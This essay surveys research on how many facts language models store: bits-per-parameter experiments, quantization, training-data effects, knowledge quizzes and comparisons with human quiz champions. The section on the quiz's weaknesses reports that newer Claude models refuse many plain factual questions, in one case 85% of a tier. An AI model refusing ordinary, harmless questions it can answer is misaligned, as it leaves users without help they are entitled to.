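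Allen-Zhu and Li also found two bits per parameter, but the match with the perceptron limit is most likely a coincidence. They measured their figure and did not derive it from the limit, and Morris and colleagues cite both results without suggesting a link. The perceptron limit concerns whether suitable weights exist at all, while the biography experiments measure what training finds in a given time. Other Transformers have stored between 3.5 and 4 bits per parameter, and the recurrent networks stored about 5 on a task that Collins and colleagues modelled on Gardner's. These results would be impossible if the perceptron limit applied to networks with several layers.

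### What rounding the parameters does

Allen-Zhu and Li derived their figure of two bits per parameter from the loss of 16-bit models, and they tested quantization separately. Morris and colleagues mistakenly write that it came "via quantization".

Even full models lost almost nothing at 8 bits. At 4 bits, they stored only about 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter, though a 4-bit parameter could in principle hold two. A more likely reason for the drop than lack of space is that training had spread the knowledge over settings finer than 4 bits can express. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one software package for rounding, and they suggest that good 4-bit models may need training that takes the rounding into account.

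Training with more than 16 bits of precision raises capacity only a little. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision to 32 bits, capacity rose 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Later results on other models are broadly similar at 8 and 4 bits. *Bits and Memories* (2026) measured how often models of three sizes could recite passages from their training text word for word. At 8 bits the models lost almost none of this ability. At 4 bits, a model with 410 million parameters lost nearly three-quarters of it, in line with the fall from 2 to 0.7 bits per parameter in the biography experiments. That model reproduced an average of 28 out of 32 tokens before its first error at full precision, but only about 12 at 4 bits. Its general ability to predict text fell by slightly less than half. Lower precision therefore seems to damage recall of exact details more than general language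 skill.

Tests of factual questions give less consistent results. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) compared full-precision models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, with versions rounded to 8 and 4 bits. Rounding generally reduced recall of facts, especially in the smaller models of each family. However, fewer bits did not always mean worse recall, and rounding sometimes improved it. One reason for the difference may be that many of the questions cover well-known facts, which the models store firmly enough to recall after some loss of precision.

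Developers can also use 4-bit numbers from the start of training. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that this slows the learning of rare facts. The paper measures how many exposures a model needs before it can recall a fact, which comparing overall loss does not show. A model trained this way might still catch up with more exposures, so the result is more about learning speed than final capacity.

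Rounding matters in practice because companies often publish 4-bit versions of their large models, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. At 0.7 bits per parameter, that model's 2.8 trillion parameters could hold about 2 trillion bits, compared with 5.6 trillion at two bits per parameter. The lower estimate assumes that Moonshot's rounding loses as much knowledge as the rounding in the biography experiments, and a better method could lose much less.

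### Where the spread comes from

The results line up better once the kind of data stands next to each figure.

| Experiment | What the model had to store | Bits in each example | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Ye | One label out of 115 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts about invented people | 52 to 62 | 2 to 2.3 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | Random tokens | 704 | 2 to 3.4 |
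| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit | Random tokens | 704 | 3.5 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random tokens | 704 | 3.95 |
| Collins and colleagues | Yes-or-no labels | 1 | 3 to 6 |

The number of bits per example clearly does not decide the result, since yes-or-no labels carry the least information and gave the highest figure. The way researchers trained their networks plausibly explains both the highest and lowest figures. The important disagreement is between two bits per parameter for facts and 3.5 to 4 for random tokens, because in both cases researchers trained ordinary Transformers to find their limit.

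Numerical precision cannot explain the difference. Both main results come from 16-bit training, and Allen-Zhu and Li got nearly identical results with the two common 16-bit formats.

Model size does not explain the difference either. The two teams tested overlapping sizes, and neither found that the ratio changed steadily as models grew. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) objects that both figures hold only for a specific size of data set. This objection is too strong, since both teams varied the amount of data as well as model size. The same paper reports that the smallest network width at which a Transformer memorizes everything grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. This can't continue indefinitely if the items are random. Squaring the number of items would only double the width and roughly quadruple the parameters, so the data would soon contain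 more bits than the parameters can store.

Training length looks like a more promising explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li showed their models each fact 1,000 times. Morris and colleagues trained every model on about two billion sequences, counting repeats, so a model that 36,000 sequences just filled was trained on each one about 57,000 times. More training also raised the figures within single studies. The biography models stored twice as much after 1,000 exposures as after 100, and the whole-model result of Tan and colleagues rose from 3.04 bits after 16,000 training steps to 3.95 after 256,000.

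The first of those two readings, however, is a problem for this explanation. The data set held at least about eight bits for every trained parameter, so after 16,000 steps the model had seen each sequence no more than about 330 times, far fewer than 1,000. It already stored three bits per parameter. Longer training would probably raise the figure for biographies somewhat, but the number of exposures alone can't explain why it is lower.

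The figures also depend on what is counted as stored. Morris and colleagues count every token, whereas the biography formula leaves out the sentence templates and the lists of possible values. In a large model, though, 300 short templates take up a negligible share of the parameters. A biography also requires the model to look up each value by the person's name, often from several sentences earlier, which may use parameters less efficiently than continuing a fixed string. But the variants with one fixed biography per person and with random symbols as values also gave about two bits per parameter.

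The remaining possible explanations are details of the training procedure, such as learning rates and weight decay. The adapter experiments show that such a detail can change a result more than fourfold. The gap between two and 3.5 bits has no firm explanation yet, because none of these teams ran the obvious test of training the same models in the same way on both biographies and random tokens.

Two bits per parameter is the better figure for facts, because it comes from models that were trained on facts and could answer questions about most of them. Models stored random tokens at a higher rate, so two is probably not a physical limit. At that rate, Kimi K3.1 Pro could hold about 10 trillion bits instead of 5.6 trillion, if results from such small models apply to larger ones.

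## How much do models trained on the web actually know?

Two bits per parameter is close to a best case. The biography models were trained on every fact 1,000 times and on almost nothing else. In web text, by contrast, some facts appear in millions of documents, most appear in a handful, and much of the text contains nothing worth storing. Nobody has measured how many bits a web-trained model holds, because nobody knows how many bits the web contains. The evidence is indirect and comes from laboratory experiments that imitate one feature of the web at a time and from quizzes that test which real facts a model can recall.

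### Facts that appear a hundred times

Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored at most about one bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times in the training data, half as much as when each fact appeared 1,000 times. This peak was similar for models with 1 million and half a billion parameters, so a model ten times larger stored about ten times as much. Better recall in larger models therefore doesn't prove that they are storing as much as they can.

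A model can encounter the same fact many times in one pass through its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li guess that it might encounter the capital of the United States 1,000 times in one pass through Wikipedia, and a million times in one pass through Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. A less common fact, such as the opening year of a small museum, may appear in only a few places.

After 100 exposures to each fact, GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much knowledge as the LLaMA and Mistral designs, even when those were trained with the best of several learning rates. Allen-Zhu and Li replaced LLaMA's components with GPT-2's one at a time and traced most of the gap to the gated MLP, a variant in which one set of signals scales another. They think the gated MLP is harder to train. A gap this size can reduce correct answers from 90% to 70%.

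### Text with nothing to learn

To imitate a web full of useless text, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mix of two sets of biographies. One eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies, whose subjects appeared 100 times each. The rest came from junk biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared about once or less, too rarely for a model to learn anything about them. (The paper gives 0.2 appearances for a run with 200,000 people in the useful set, but the stated mixture implies about 1.4.) The researchers trained eight times as long as they did without junk and counted only the bits learned from the useful biographies.

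The capacity for useful facts fell by as much as a factor of 20. The paper reports each result as a ratio to the run with 100 exposures and no junk. Applying those ratios to one bit per parameter gives rough absolute figures:

| Training text | Exposures of each useful fact | Useful bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Useful only | 1,000 | 2 |
| Useful only | 100 | 1 |
| Seven eighths junk | 100 | 0.05 |
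| Seven eighths junk | 300 | 0.3 |
| Seven eighths junk | 600 | 0.7 |
| Seven eighths junk | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| Seven eighths junk, useful text marked | 100 | 0.5 |
| Seven eighths junk, useful text marked | 300 | 1 |
| Seven eighths repetitive text | 100 | 1 |

In the last row, the other seven eighths of the text described only 1,000 people over and over, and the models stored as many useful facts as they did without it. The damage therefore came from facts that never recurred, not from the amount of other text. This may be because every new junk biography contains names and dates the model cannot predict, so each training step adjusts the parameters to fit details that will not come up again. Allen-Zhu and Li describe the effect as slower learning, which fits the recovery with more exposures.

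Putting one special token at the start of every useful biography shrank the loss of stored knowledge from twentyfold to twofold, and with 300 exposures the loss disappeared. The experimenters didn't tell the model what the token meant. It learned to store the text that followed the token through training alone. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could do the same by putting the domain name, such as wikipedia.org, in front of each web page.

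The twentyfold figure probably overstates the loss on web text. The junk biographies looked exactly like the useful ones, so a model could not tell them apart without the marker. A page of product serial numbers looks quite different from an encyclopedia article, and that difference in style may work as a marker. If so, the loss should be nearer to twofold, but no one has measured it on web text.

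### Experts that are mostly idle

The largest open models are mixture-of-experts models, which also lose some capacity per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each MLP in GPT-2 with 32 small ones and routed each token to just one of them, so the model used 8.8% of its parameters at a time. Capacity fell 1.3-fold at 1,000 exposures and 1.5-fold at 100, which works out to roughly 1.5 and 0.7 bits per parameter. It would have fallen about elevenfold if only the active parameters could hold facts.

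At the full rate of two bits per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters could hold 5.6 trillion bits. The mixture-of-experts loss lowers this to 4.3 trillion. If each fact appears only 100 times in training, the estimate falls to about 1.9 trillion, and the twentyfold loss from junk data reduces it to about 0.09 trillion. The last two steps are crude, because Allen-Zhu and Li did not test the losses together, and Kimi K3 is far larger and sparser than any model they trained (it uses 16 of 896 experts per token). The laboratory results are compatible with anything from about 0.1 to 4 trillion bits.

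### A quiz in seven steps

Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests real models with 1,400 questions about real facts that no one can work out by reasoning, such as the year a town was founded. GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, 557 came from Wikidata (a structured database linked to Wikipedia), and 345 are about computer scientists. Li wrote or carried over the remaining 97. He needed databases for the hard questions because a model can't write questions about facts it doesn't hold. About 82% of GPT-5's questions were easy, however obscure he asked them to be.

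Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 using six "landmark" models of increasing size. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly, and tier 7 holds the questions that no landmark can answer. He dropped questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong.

| Tier | Example | Landmark model | Gain in tier score per tenfold size (points) |
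|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7.2 |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Year of the Battle of Hastings | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Research field of the computer scientist Peter Druschel | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Year in which Eliot, Maine, was founded | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Research field of the computer scientist Jeffrey Helt | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 7.7 |
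| 7 | Country in which Tadekho Hill lies | None | 2.2 |

A model's score is the average of its seven tier scores. Wrong answers and refusals count as zero. On questions about computer scientists, a model gets full credit for naming the person's field and one verifiable detail, such as a paper or an employer, and half credit for the field alone.

Li then plotted the scores of 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, against the logarithm of their size. The points lie close to a straight line, which accounts for 91% of the variation. Each tenfold increase in parameters adds 15.9 percentage points to the score, so a doubling adds just under five. To check the fit, he left out one model at a time and estimated its size from the rest. Half of the estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the true size, and 86% were within a factor of three.

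The figure of 16 points depends mostly on how Li built the quiz. Every tier has the same weight, about 14 points. The landmarks for tiers 1 to 5 run from 0.5 billion to 1 trillion parameters, which is 3.3 tenfold steps. Moving from the first landmark to the last adds four tiers, or 57 points, so the quiz's design nearly guarantees a slope of about 17 points per tenfold step. The figure doesn't mean that a model ten times larger knows only 16% more, because obscure facts greatly outnumber famous ones, and 200 questions in a hard tier therefore represent far more facts than 200 in an easy one. Stored knowledge could grow in direct proportion to size, as in the biography experiments, while the quiz score grows by a fixed number of points for each tenfold step.

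Li's main finding is that models from 19 companies, trained on different text, line up by size on a ladder built from only six of them. Kandpal and colleagues, whom Li cites, had earlier found a similar straight line for rare facts within one family of models. Size clearly matters a great deal for rare facts, although a quiz score can't be converted into a number of bits.

### How far to trust the quiz

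Li posted the first version after about four days of work in which AI agents generated the paper, the code and the questions. The paper attracted attention for its estimates of the size of closed models, including 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and found two serious problems.

The scoring at that time subtracted a point for each wrong answer. According to the paper, tier scores could go below zero, but the code rounded negative scores up to zero. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess more often than large ones, and made the line too flat, so that a small difference in score became a large difference in estimated size. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because several researchers or places shared a name. After both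 corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They regard this figure as evidence that the method is unreliable, not as a better guess.

Li's reply conceded the main point. He recalculated the estimates under different scoring rules and different sets of open models, and GPT-5.5 came out anywhere from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion. In the revised paper he dropped the penalty for wrong answers, removed 89 faulty questions and reported ranges:

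| Closed model | Score | Central estimate (trillion parameters) | 90% range (trillion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 | 1.5 to 15.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 | 1.1 to 11.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 | 0.07 to 0.75 |

The range extends about threefold in each direction, but that is too narrow for the largest models. The calibration includes open models of only two sizes at that scale, 1 and 1.6 trillion parameters, so the estimates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 extend the line beyond the data. Moonshot's Kimi K3 provides a test of the line, which predicts a score of about 79% for a model of its size, 2.8 trillion parameters.

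Another weakness of the quiz is that a model can score low because it refuses to answer, not because it lacks the knowledge. The estimate for Claude Opus falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 0.24 trillion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to the newer versions refusing far more often. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51% where its predecessor had scored 73%, and it refused 85% of tier 5 questions, up from 15%. The newer model may well hold the same facts. For models like these, the estimated size is a lower bound.

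An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded all the answers. Li estimates from a manual check that its error rate is 0.1 to 0.2%, which would be negligible. The grading rules may affect the scores more than these errors do. Sturb and LawrenceC found that Claude models earned full marks on the researcher questions unusually often, perhaps because they tend to cite evidence at length. Those questions make up 43% of the three hardest tiers, so the top of the scale depends heavily on one narrow kind of fact.

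The fit is also close partly because Li excluded open models that refused too often or had lost knowledge in later training. In a set of 100 open models he used for another test, size accounted for 82% of the variation instead of 91%.

Sturb and LawrenceC also weaken the case that total parameters predict recall much better than active ones. In Li's data, total parameters explained 67% of the variation and active parameters 41%, but the active counts of his models fall mostly between 10 and 40 billion, and a narrow spread makes any fit look worse. In the first version of the quiz, the typical error in predicting a model's size was only about 13% larger for active parameters than for total ones. The biography experiment is better evidence that idle experts store facts, because it varied only the design.

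### Newer models of the same size know no more

Small models have improved quickly. The "Densing Law", proposed by Xiao and colleagues in 2024, holds that ability per parameter doubles roughly every 3.5 months. To measure this, they estimate how large a reference model would need to be to match a given model's test scores, then divide that size by the model's actual size. If the law applied to facts, a small new model would soon store as many as a large old one.

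Li tested this on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, with a regression on size and release date. Under the law, a model of the same size released 3.5 months later should score as if it were twice as large, a gain of 1.3 points a month. The actual gain was 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is far below the prediction and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

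Facts per parameter could still be improving slowly. Li's central estimate corresponds to about a 1.3-fold gain a year, and the top of his interval to about 1.8-fold. By comparison, the Densing Law amounts to an elevenfold gain in ability per parameter each year.

This is the paper's most robust result. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the test on the first version with and without the rounding error, with adjustments for company and model family, and without the landmark models. The trend always stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero. They point out that the law was not meant to cover factual recall, so Li has found a limit to its scope rather than refuted it.

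Other tests show the same contrast. For models of a given size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require reasoning, rose by about two points a month. Scores on SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, rose by 0.03 points a month, though Li had SimpleQA results for only ten models.

Li explains the difference by arguing that reasoning skills can be compressed and arbitrary facts cannot. A founding year does take about nine bits in any network, but this would produce a flat trend only if models already stored facts near their limit. A model that stores one bit per parameter could double its knowledge without exceeding any information-theoretic limit. The flat trend may instead mean that recent changes in training did little to improve knowledge of rare facts. Refusals could also hide a gain if newer open models decline to answer more often, as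 newer Claude models do.

### Size and frequency together

A larger model recalls more, but which facts it recalls depends on how often the training text states them. Li could not count these statements directly, so he compared recall with signs of how much people write about a subject. For 78 questions with data on English Wikipedia page views, the correlation between views and the share of models that answered correctly was 0.77. The correlation with the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the subject was weaker, at 0.50.

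A model can see a subject many times in training but see a particular fact about it only rarely. Among obscure places and institutions, models recalled names 30% of the time and founding years 26% of the time. Among prominent ones, recall rose to 73% for names but only 47% for years. Every mention of a famous bridge repeats its name, but very few give the year it opened. Founding years of towns were especially hard to recall, perhaps because they tend to appear in one paragraph of a history section.

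Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put size and frequency into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to niches with fewer than 50. Software checked the title, authors, year, venue and identifier of 8,913 references against online databases, and contradictions lowered the score. For the main analysis they used 16 dense models from four families, with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, and fitted

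quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The numbers α, β and γ come from the fit.

Size and frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality. Within single families, they explained 74% to 94%, but each family had only three to six models, and a line through three points nearly always fits well. In a simpler linear fit, tenfold more parameters raised quality by about 22 points in the Llama family, and tenfold more publications raised it by about 8 points across all families. The publication figure probably understates the effect of repetition, because most new papers on a topic add new facts rather than repeat old ones.

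Smith and colleagues explain the pattern with superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has independent directions to represent them in. The stored concepts overlap, so recalling one also picks up a little of many others, which acts as noise. Two random directions in a space of *N* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, so the noise falls as the network grows. Repetition in training strengthens the signal for a fact, and the model recalls the fact when that signal rises above the noise.

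This account would explain why large models know rarer facts even if they are far below their storage capacity. It is not yet well tested. Smith and colleagues note that their data fit the formula but don't rule out others, and that they can't check the theory's individual assumptions from these results. The scores also favour the best-known works, because the models chose which references to give.

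### Facts that are stored but not retrieved

A model can answer a question wrongly even when it has stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated missing facts from stored facts that models fail to recall, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there.

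The researchers tested whether a model stores a fact by giving it the Wikipedia text that leads up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and asking it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. They tested recall by asking four questions without the surrounding text, two in the original direction and two reversed. The model had to be right more than half the time on all four. They gave 13 models eight attempts at each question, both with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

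GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% of them without thinking. Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts that the models could not recall directly. The leading models stored rare facts at a rate only a few percentage points below popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 points lower. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones, although the models picked the right answer from a list equally well in both directions.

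The size of the recall problem depends partly on the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on at least one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 10% chance of failing each question would miss at least one of the four for 34% of the facts. Failures on related questions surely tend to coincide, so the effect is smaller, but a single plain question would still have produced a lower failure rate. The storage test could also count facts the model hasn't stored if the surrounding text gave the answer away, though the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. The test seems to miss few stored facts, since fewer than 0.5% of facts failed it but passed the recall test without thinking.

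In the biography experiments, too, models that read a single fixed version of each biography could recite it but could answer almost no questions about it. A quiz score therefore understates what a model stores, and the comparison with people depends on whether we count facts that a model can complete in context but cannot produce when asked.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that future gains may depend less on larger models and more on better use of what models already store. This seems right for Wikipedia, but Wikipedia is a small and often repeated part of the web. If its 4.5 billion English words hold as many bits per word as the invented biographies, they hold about 4.3 billion bits in total, between 0.1% and 5% of the laboratory-based range for a model the size of Kimi K3. We would expect a model that large to store nearly all of Wikipedia, so the fact that it does leaves open how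 much it stores of everything else.

On Li's questions, thinking raised scores by only 2.3 points on average. The gains were largest on questions of medium difficulty, and tier 7, the hardest, showed none. The best models answered 22 to 28% of that tier correctly, and Li attributes part of this to lucky guesses. Extra thinking can't bring back facts that a model never stored, so storage is probably the limit for facts this obscure.

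## Do language models recall more facts than any person?

The largest language models very probably recall more general-knowledge facts than any person, although nobody appears to have run the test that would settle the question. In published studies, mostly of models from 2024 and 2025, models beat ordinary quiz players by a wide margin and most experienced players by a smaller one. The conclusion assumes that current models would also beat the world's best quizzers, and that whoever wins a quiz knows more facts in total.

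### Ordinary players

The widest gap comes from a study in Japan, *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025), which used 3,968 questions from a quiz app whose players race to press a buzzer. On average, 41.6% of the players who responded to a question got it right. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given a few examples of the format and then only the question text, got 95.0% right.

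This comparison favors the model because players racing each other often answer before they have seen the whole question. The researchers therefore also gave GPT-4o shortened questions.

| Who answered | Part of the question available | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | First three quarters | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o | First half | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | First quarter | 44.2% |
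| App players | As much as they waited for | 41.6% |

GPT-4o, given a quarter of each question, did slightly better than players who could wait for more of it. Those players' skill is unknown, but people who use a quiz app probably know more trivia than the general public.

GPT-4o's lead over the players was smaller when the answer had no Wikipedia article of its own. It got 12.7% of those questions wrong, compared with 3.4% when the answer had an article. The players did about equally well on both kinds, so the model's lead shrank from 55 points to 47. The model also missed some questions that most people find easy. For example, two-thirds of the players knew that the portable camping light whose name comes from the Ancient Greek word for "torch" is a lantern, but GPT-4o often answered "torch".

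### Experienced players

Tests of stronger players mostly use quizbowl, an academic quiz in which each question is a paragraph of clues that starts hard and ends with a giveaway. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024) explains that quizbowl appeals to researchers because a public collection of games records the answers that many players of different skill gave to the same questions.

In the first of two recent studies, *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025), 17 teams of experienced quiz players competed against GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small model from Mistral. In live matches, the best quarter of the human teams had more than twice the best model's rate of correct answers. Professional question writers had reworked the 243 questions until GPT-3.5 could answer them only near the end of each question, which favours people. However, the models' prompts included similar past questions with their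 answers, so the models were not working from memory alone.

A live match also rewards good judgement about when to press the buzzer. To measure knowledge separately, the researchers asked fifteen players to write down an answer after every clue. Three-quarters of the players were less accurate than the GPT-4 models for most of a question. In this test, the finding that the top quarter beat the models is therefore based on about four people.

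The balance had shifted by the time Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised the tournaments described in *AI, Take the Wheel*. The 23 human players had competed for 3.2 years on average, and several had appeared on national game shows. They formed nine teams and played alongside 16 AI agents that entrants in an open competition had built from models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some agents consulted several models before answering, but the paper describes no search step. In the bonus rounds, each team of up to three people agreed on an answer before seeing the answers of its two AI teammates.

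| Who had the right answer | Share of bonus answers |
|---|---|
| The human team, before seeing the AI answers | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI teammates, picked at random | 59.4% |
| At least one of the two AI teammates | 77.6% |
| The human team or at least one AI teammate | 81.2% |

The last two rows differ by 3.6 points, which is how often the people knew an answer that neither AI teammate had. In 38.4% of cases, an AI teammate had an answer that nobody on the human team knew. These figures describe agents that the teams had chosen. The 16 agents ranged from 30% to 80% in accuracy, so the weakest were less accurate than a typical team. The questions were also meant to be hard for both people and AI. But the models behind the agents were already old when the paper appeared, and newer ones would probably have widened the gap.

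### The best players in the world

In 2011, IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two record-setting champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* Watson looked up its answers in a stored collection of about a billion documents, so its victory is little evidence of how much a network can hold in its parameters.

*Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (Noever and McKee, 2026) tested models without a library like Watson's on *Jeopardy!* clues. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 96% of a random sample of 300 clues and 95% of another 300 from 2025. Watson scored 75% on all the clues in its match and 94% on those it was confident enough to answer. The 2025 clues, which the paper describes as unseen, were new to the small model in the same study because its training ended earlier. Claude Opus 4.8 came out in 2026, however, so its training text may have included them.

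The small model, a 9-gigabyte version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, gives cleaner evidence. It correctly answered 67% of all 529,939 clues broadcast since 1984 and 65% of those broadcast after its training, so it was mostly not reciting old clues. Its score also shows that the claim doesn't apply to every language model. Five models small enough for a home computer scored between 58% and 74% on a smaller sample, and a strong contestant could plausibly do better than that, though the study tested no people.

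The annual World Quizzing Championship is one measure of how well the best human players recall facts. In 2017 Kevin Ashman of England won it for a record sixth time against 2,877 other players, with 169 points out of 210, or 80%. A model that gets 95% of *Jeopardy!* clues right might well beat that score, but the championship's questions are different and probably harder, and no current model seems to have a published score on them.

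The closest thing to a direct contest between people and recent models was Uzbekistan's championship in *What? Where? When?*, a team quiz popular in Russian-speaking countries, on 29 November 2026. AI systems were given the same questions as the human teams and beat them, according to NEWSru.co.il's *На чемпионате Узбекистана по ЧГК ИИ обыграл людей* (2026). This is weak evidence about memory, because the questions are puzzles that reward deduction as much as knowledge, and a national championship does not bring together the world's best players.

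### Many fields or one

These quizzes all cover subjects as varied as opera, chemistry and geography, so they measure breadth, where models have the clearest advantage. A large model has read extensively about every subject, which no person can do. In Gor and colleagues' bonus rounds, the human teams had no answer, or no confidence in their answer, about half the time.

A specialist can still know more than a language model in depth, meaning knowledge of one narrow field. In Li's quiz, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably give the field and one true detail for computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations. Researchers who cited such a person, along with former colleagues and students, could do so immediately. A model might know of more computer scientists than any of these people do and still fail on the few they know best.

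Li left machine learning researchers out of the quiz because models answer questions about them unusually well. He suggests that their work dominates the training text. An AI researcher quizzed on their own field would therefore find a model harder to beat than a specialist in a field such as operating systems would.

Specialists' advantage over models also shrinks when their community writes in public. For three years Li has asked new models about Hackergame, a yearly computer security contest at his Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones from 2023. By April 2026, three leading models could name challenges from several consecutive years. The organisers surely still know more, such as which challenges nobody solved and why, but knowing the titles no longer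 gives them an advantage over a model.

Li measured the models' failures, but nobody has tested specialists and models on the same questions about the specialists' own fields. It is safe to assume that a colleague would succeed. It is much harder to guess how many such facts a specialist knows in total, and that total matters for the claim that models hold more facts than any person. A chemist could beat a model on every question about one family of catalysts and still know far fewer facts overall.

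### Confident wrong answers

A quiz score counts "I don't know" and a wrong answer the same way. In the tests so far, people have been better than models at recognizing when they don't know the answer. In the tournaments of Gor and colleagues, human players were wrong on 20.0% of their buzzes, compared with 29.4% for AI agents. One agent, given the start of a question about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was Christ.

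Sung and colleagues found the same weakness in the GPT-4 models, which often answered before they had enough clues. Their mistakes could also be stranger than human ones. Asked to identify Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, models answered "Fermat's Little Theorem" and *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, both further off than any human player's answer.

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to which of its answers to trust. Players in Gor and colleagues' tournaments were right only about half the time when they changed their answer because of an AI teammate's confidence score, compared with 92% of the time when they relied on their own knowledge of the subject.

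When knowledge is measured in bits, as in the biography experiments, a confident error is worse than ignorance. Suppose a question has 100 equally likely answers. A model that knows nothing spreads its probability evenly and has a loss of 6.64 bits. A model that puts 90% on a wrong answer and divides the rest evenly among the other 99 has a loss of 9.95 bits, which is 3.3 bits more. Quiz scores do not reflect this difference, so they overstate the knowledge of a model that guesses confidently. Nobody has made the same calculation for quiz players, who do not report a probability for every possible answer.

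### Facts with more than one answer

Quizzes also assume each question has one correct answer, but sources often disagree, and a well-informed person may know that they do. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this knowledge with ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions that each have two or more documented answers. One asks for Mother Teresa's reported birth date, which some sources give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August.

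The researchers began with web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data, and used language models to find pairs of pages that contradicted each other. They kept a question only if a further web search found authoritative support for both answers, and human reviewers checked the result. The 32 models they tested had no access to documents or tools.

Kimi K3 did best, giving every documented answer on 52.4% of the disputed questions and only some of the answers on 45.3%. On the remaining 2.4%, it gave none or included something false. A quiz that accepted any one of the documented answers would have scored it at nearly 98%.

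Some of the missing answers were in the models' memory. GPT-5.6 Sol gave complete answers to about 31% of the questions with little or no reasoning, and to 45% when it could reason at length. In other cases a model may know about the second version but treat it as a mistake, sometimes correctly. Different models also remembered different versions. For 81% of the questions, at least one of the 32 models gave a complete answer.

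The more often the less common version appeared in the researchers' sample of web pages, the more likely models were to report both. This correlation again suggests that frequency in the training text matters, but it isn't proof, because the sample is only a stand-in for what each company trained on.

Pan and colleagues report no human scores for ElephantBench, and their results give no reason to think that people would do better overall. Most people would know neither answer to most of the questions, though a biographer of Mother Teresa would know both dates. The low failure rate is less surprising than it may seem for facts taken from discarded web pages, because the check for authoritative sources removed facts that appear only on such pages.

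### What quizzes leave out

Fact quizzes give language models an advantage because each answer has to be confirmed in a public source, and models learn from public sources. Quiz writers, Li, and the ElephantBench team all needed such sources, so their questions couldn't cover anything that people know but have never written down.

Much of what a person remembers falls outside these tests. Some of it fits the definition of a fact used here and differs from a quiz fact only in that few people know it, such as a sister's birthday, a neighbour's allergy or the name of a teacher from thirty years ago. Other memories do not reduce to a name, an attribute and a value. A person can recognise a friend's face or voice, walk through a childhood home in the dark, and tell from the sound of a car that something is wrong with it. People also remember episodes, such as what happened at a particular wedding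 and who was there. Skills like swimming or playing the violin take up memory too, and a quiz can test only facts about them.

Results on thinly documented subjects suggest how models would do on local knowledge. Averaged over all 32 models, the share of complete answers in ElephantBench was 38.7% for people, organisations and events, 12.0% for government and civic affairs, and 6.2% for consumer products and services. The models failed altogether on about a third of the questions in each of the last two fields. Pan and colleagues suggest that prices and vote counts appear less often in training text than the prominent subjects that Wikipedia covers. A shopkeeper or a town councillor knows many such details, most of which never reach the web.

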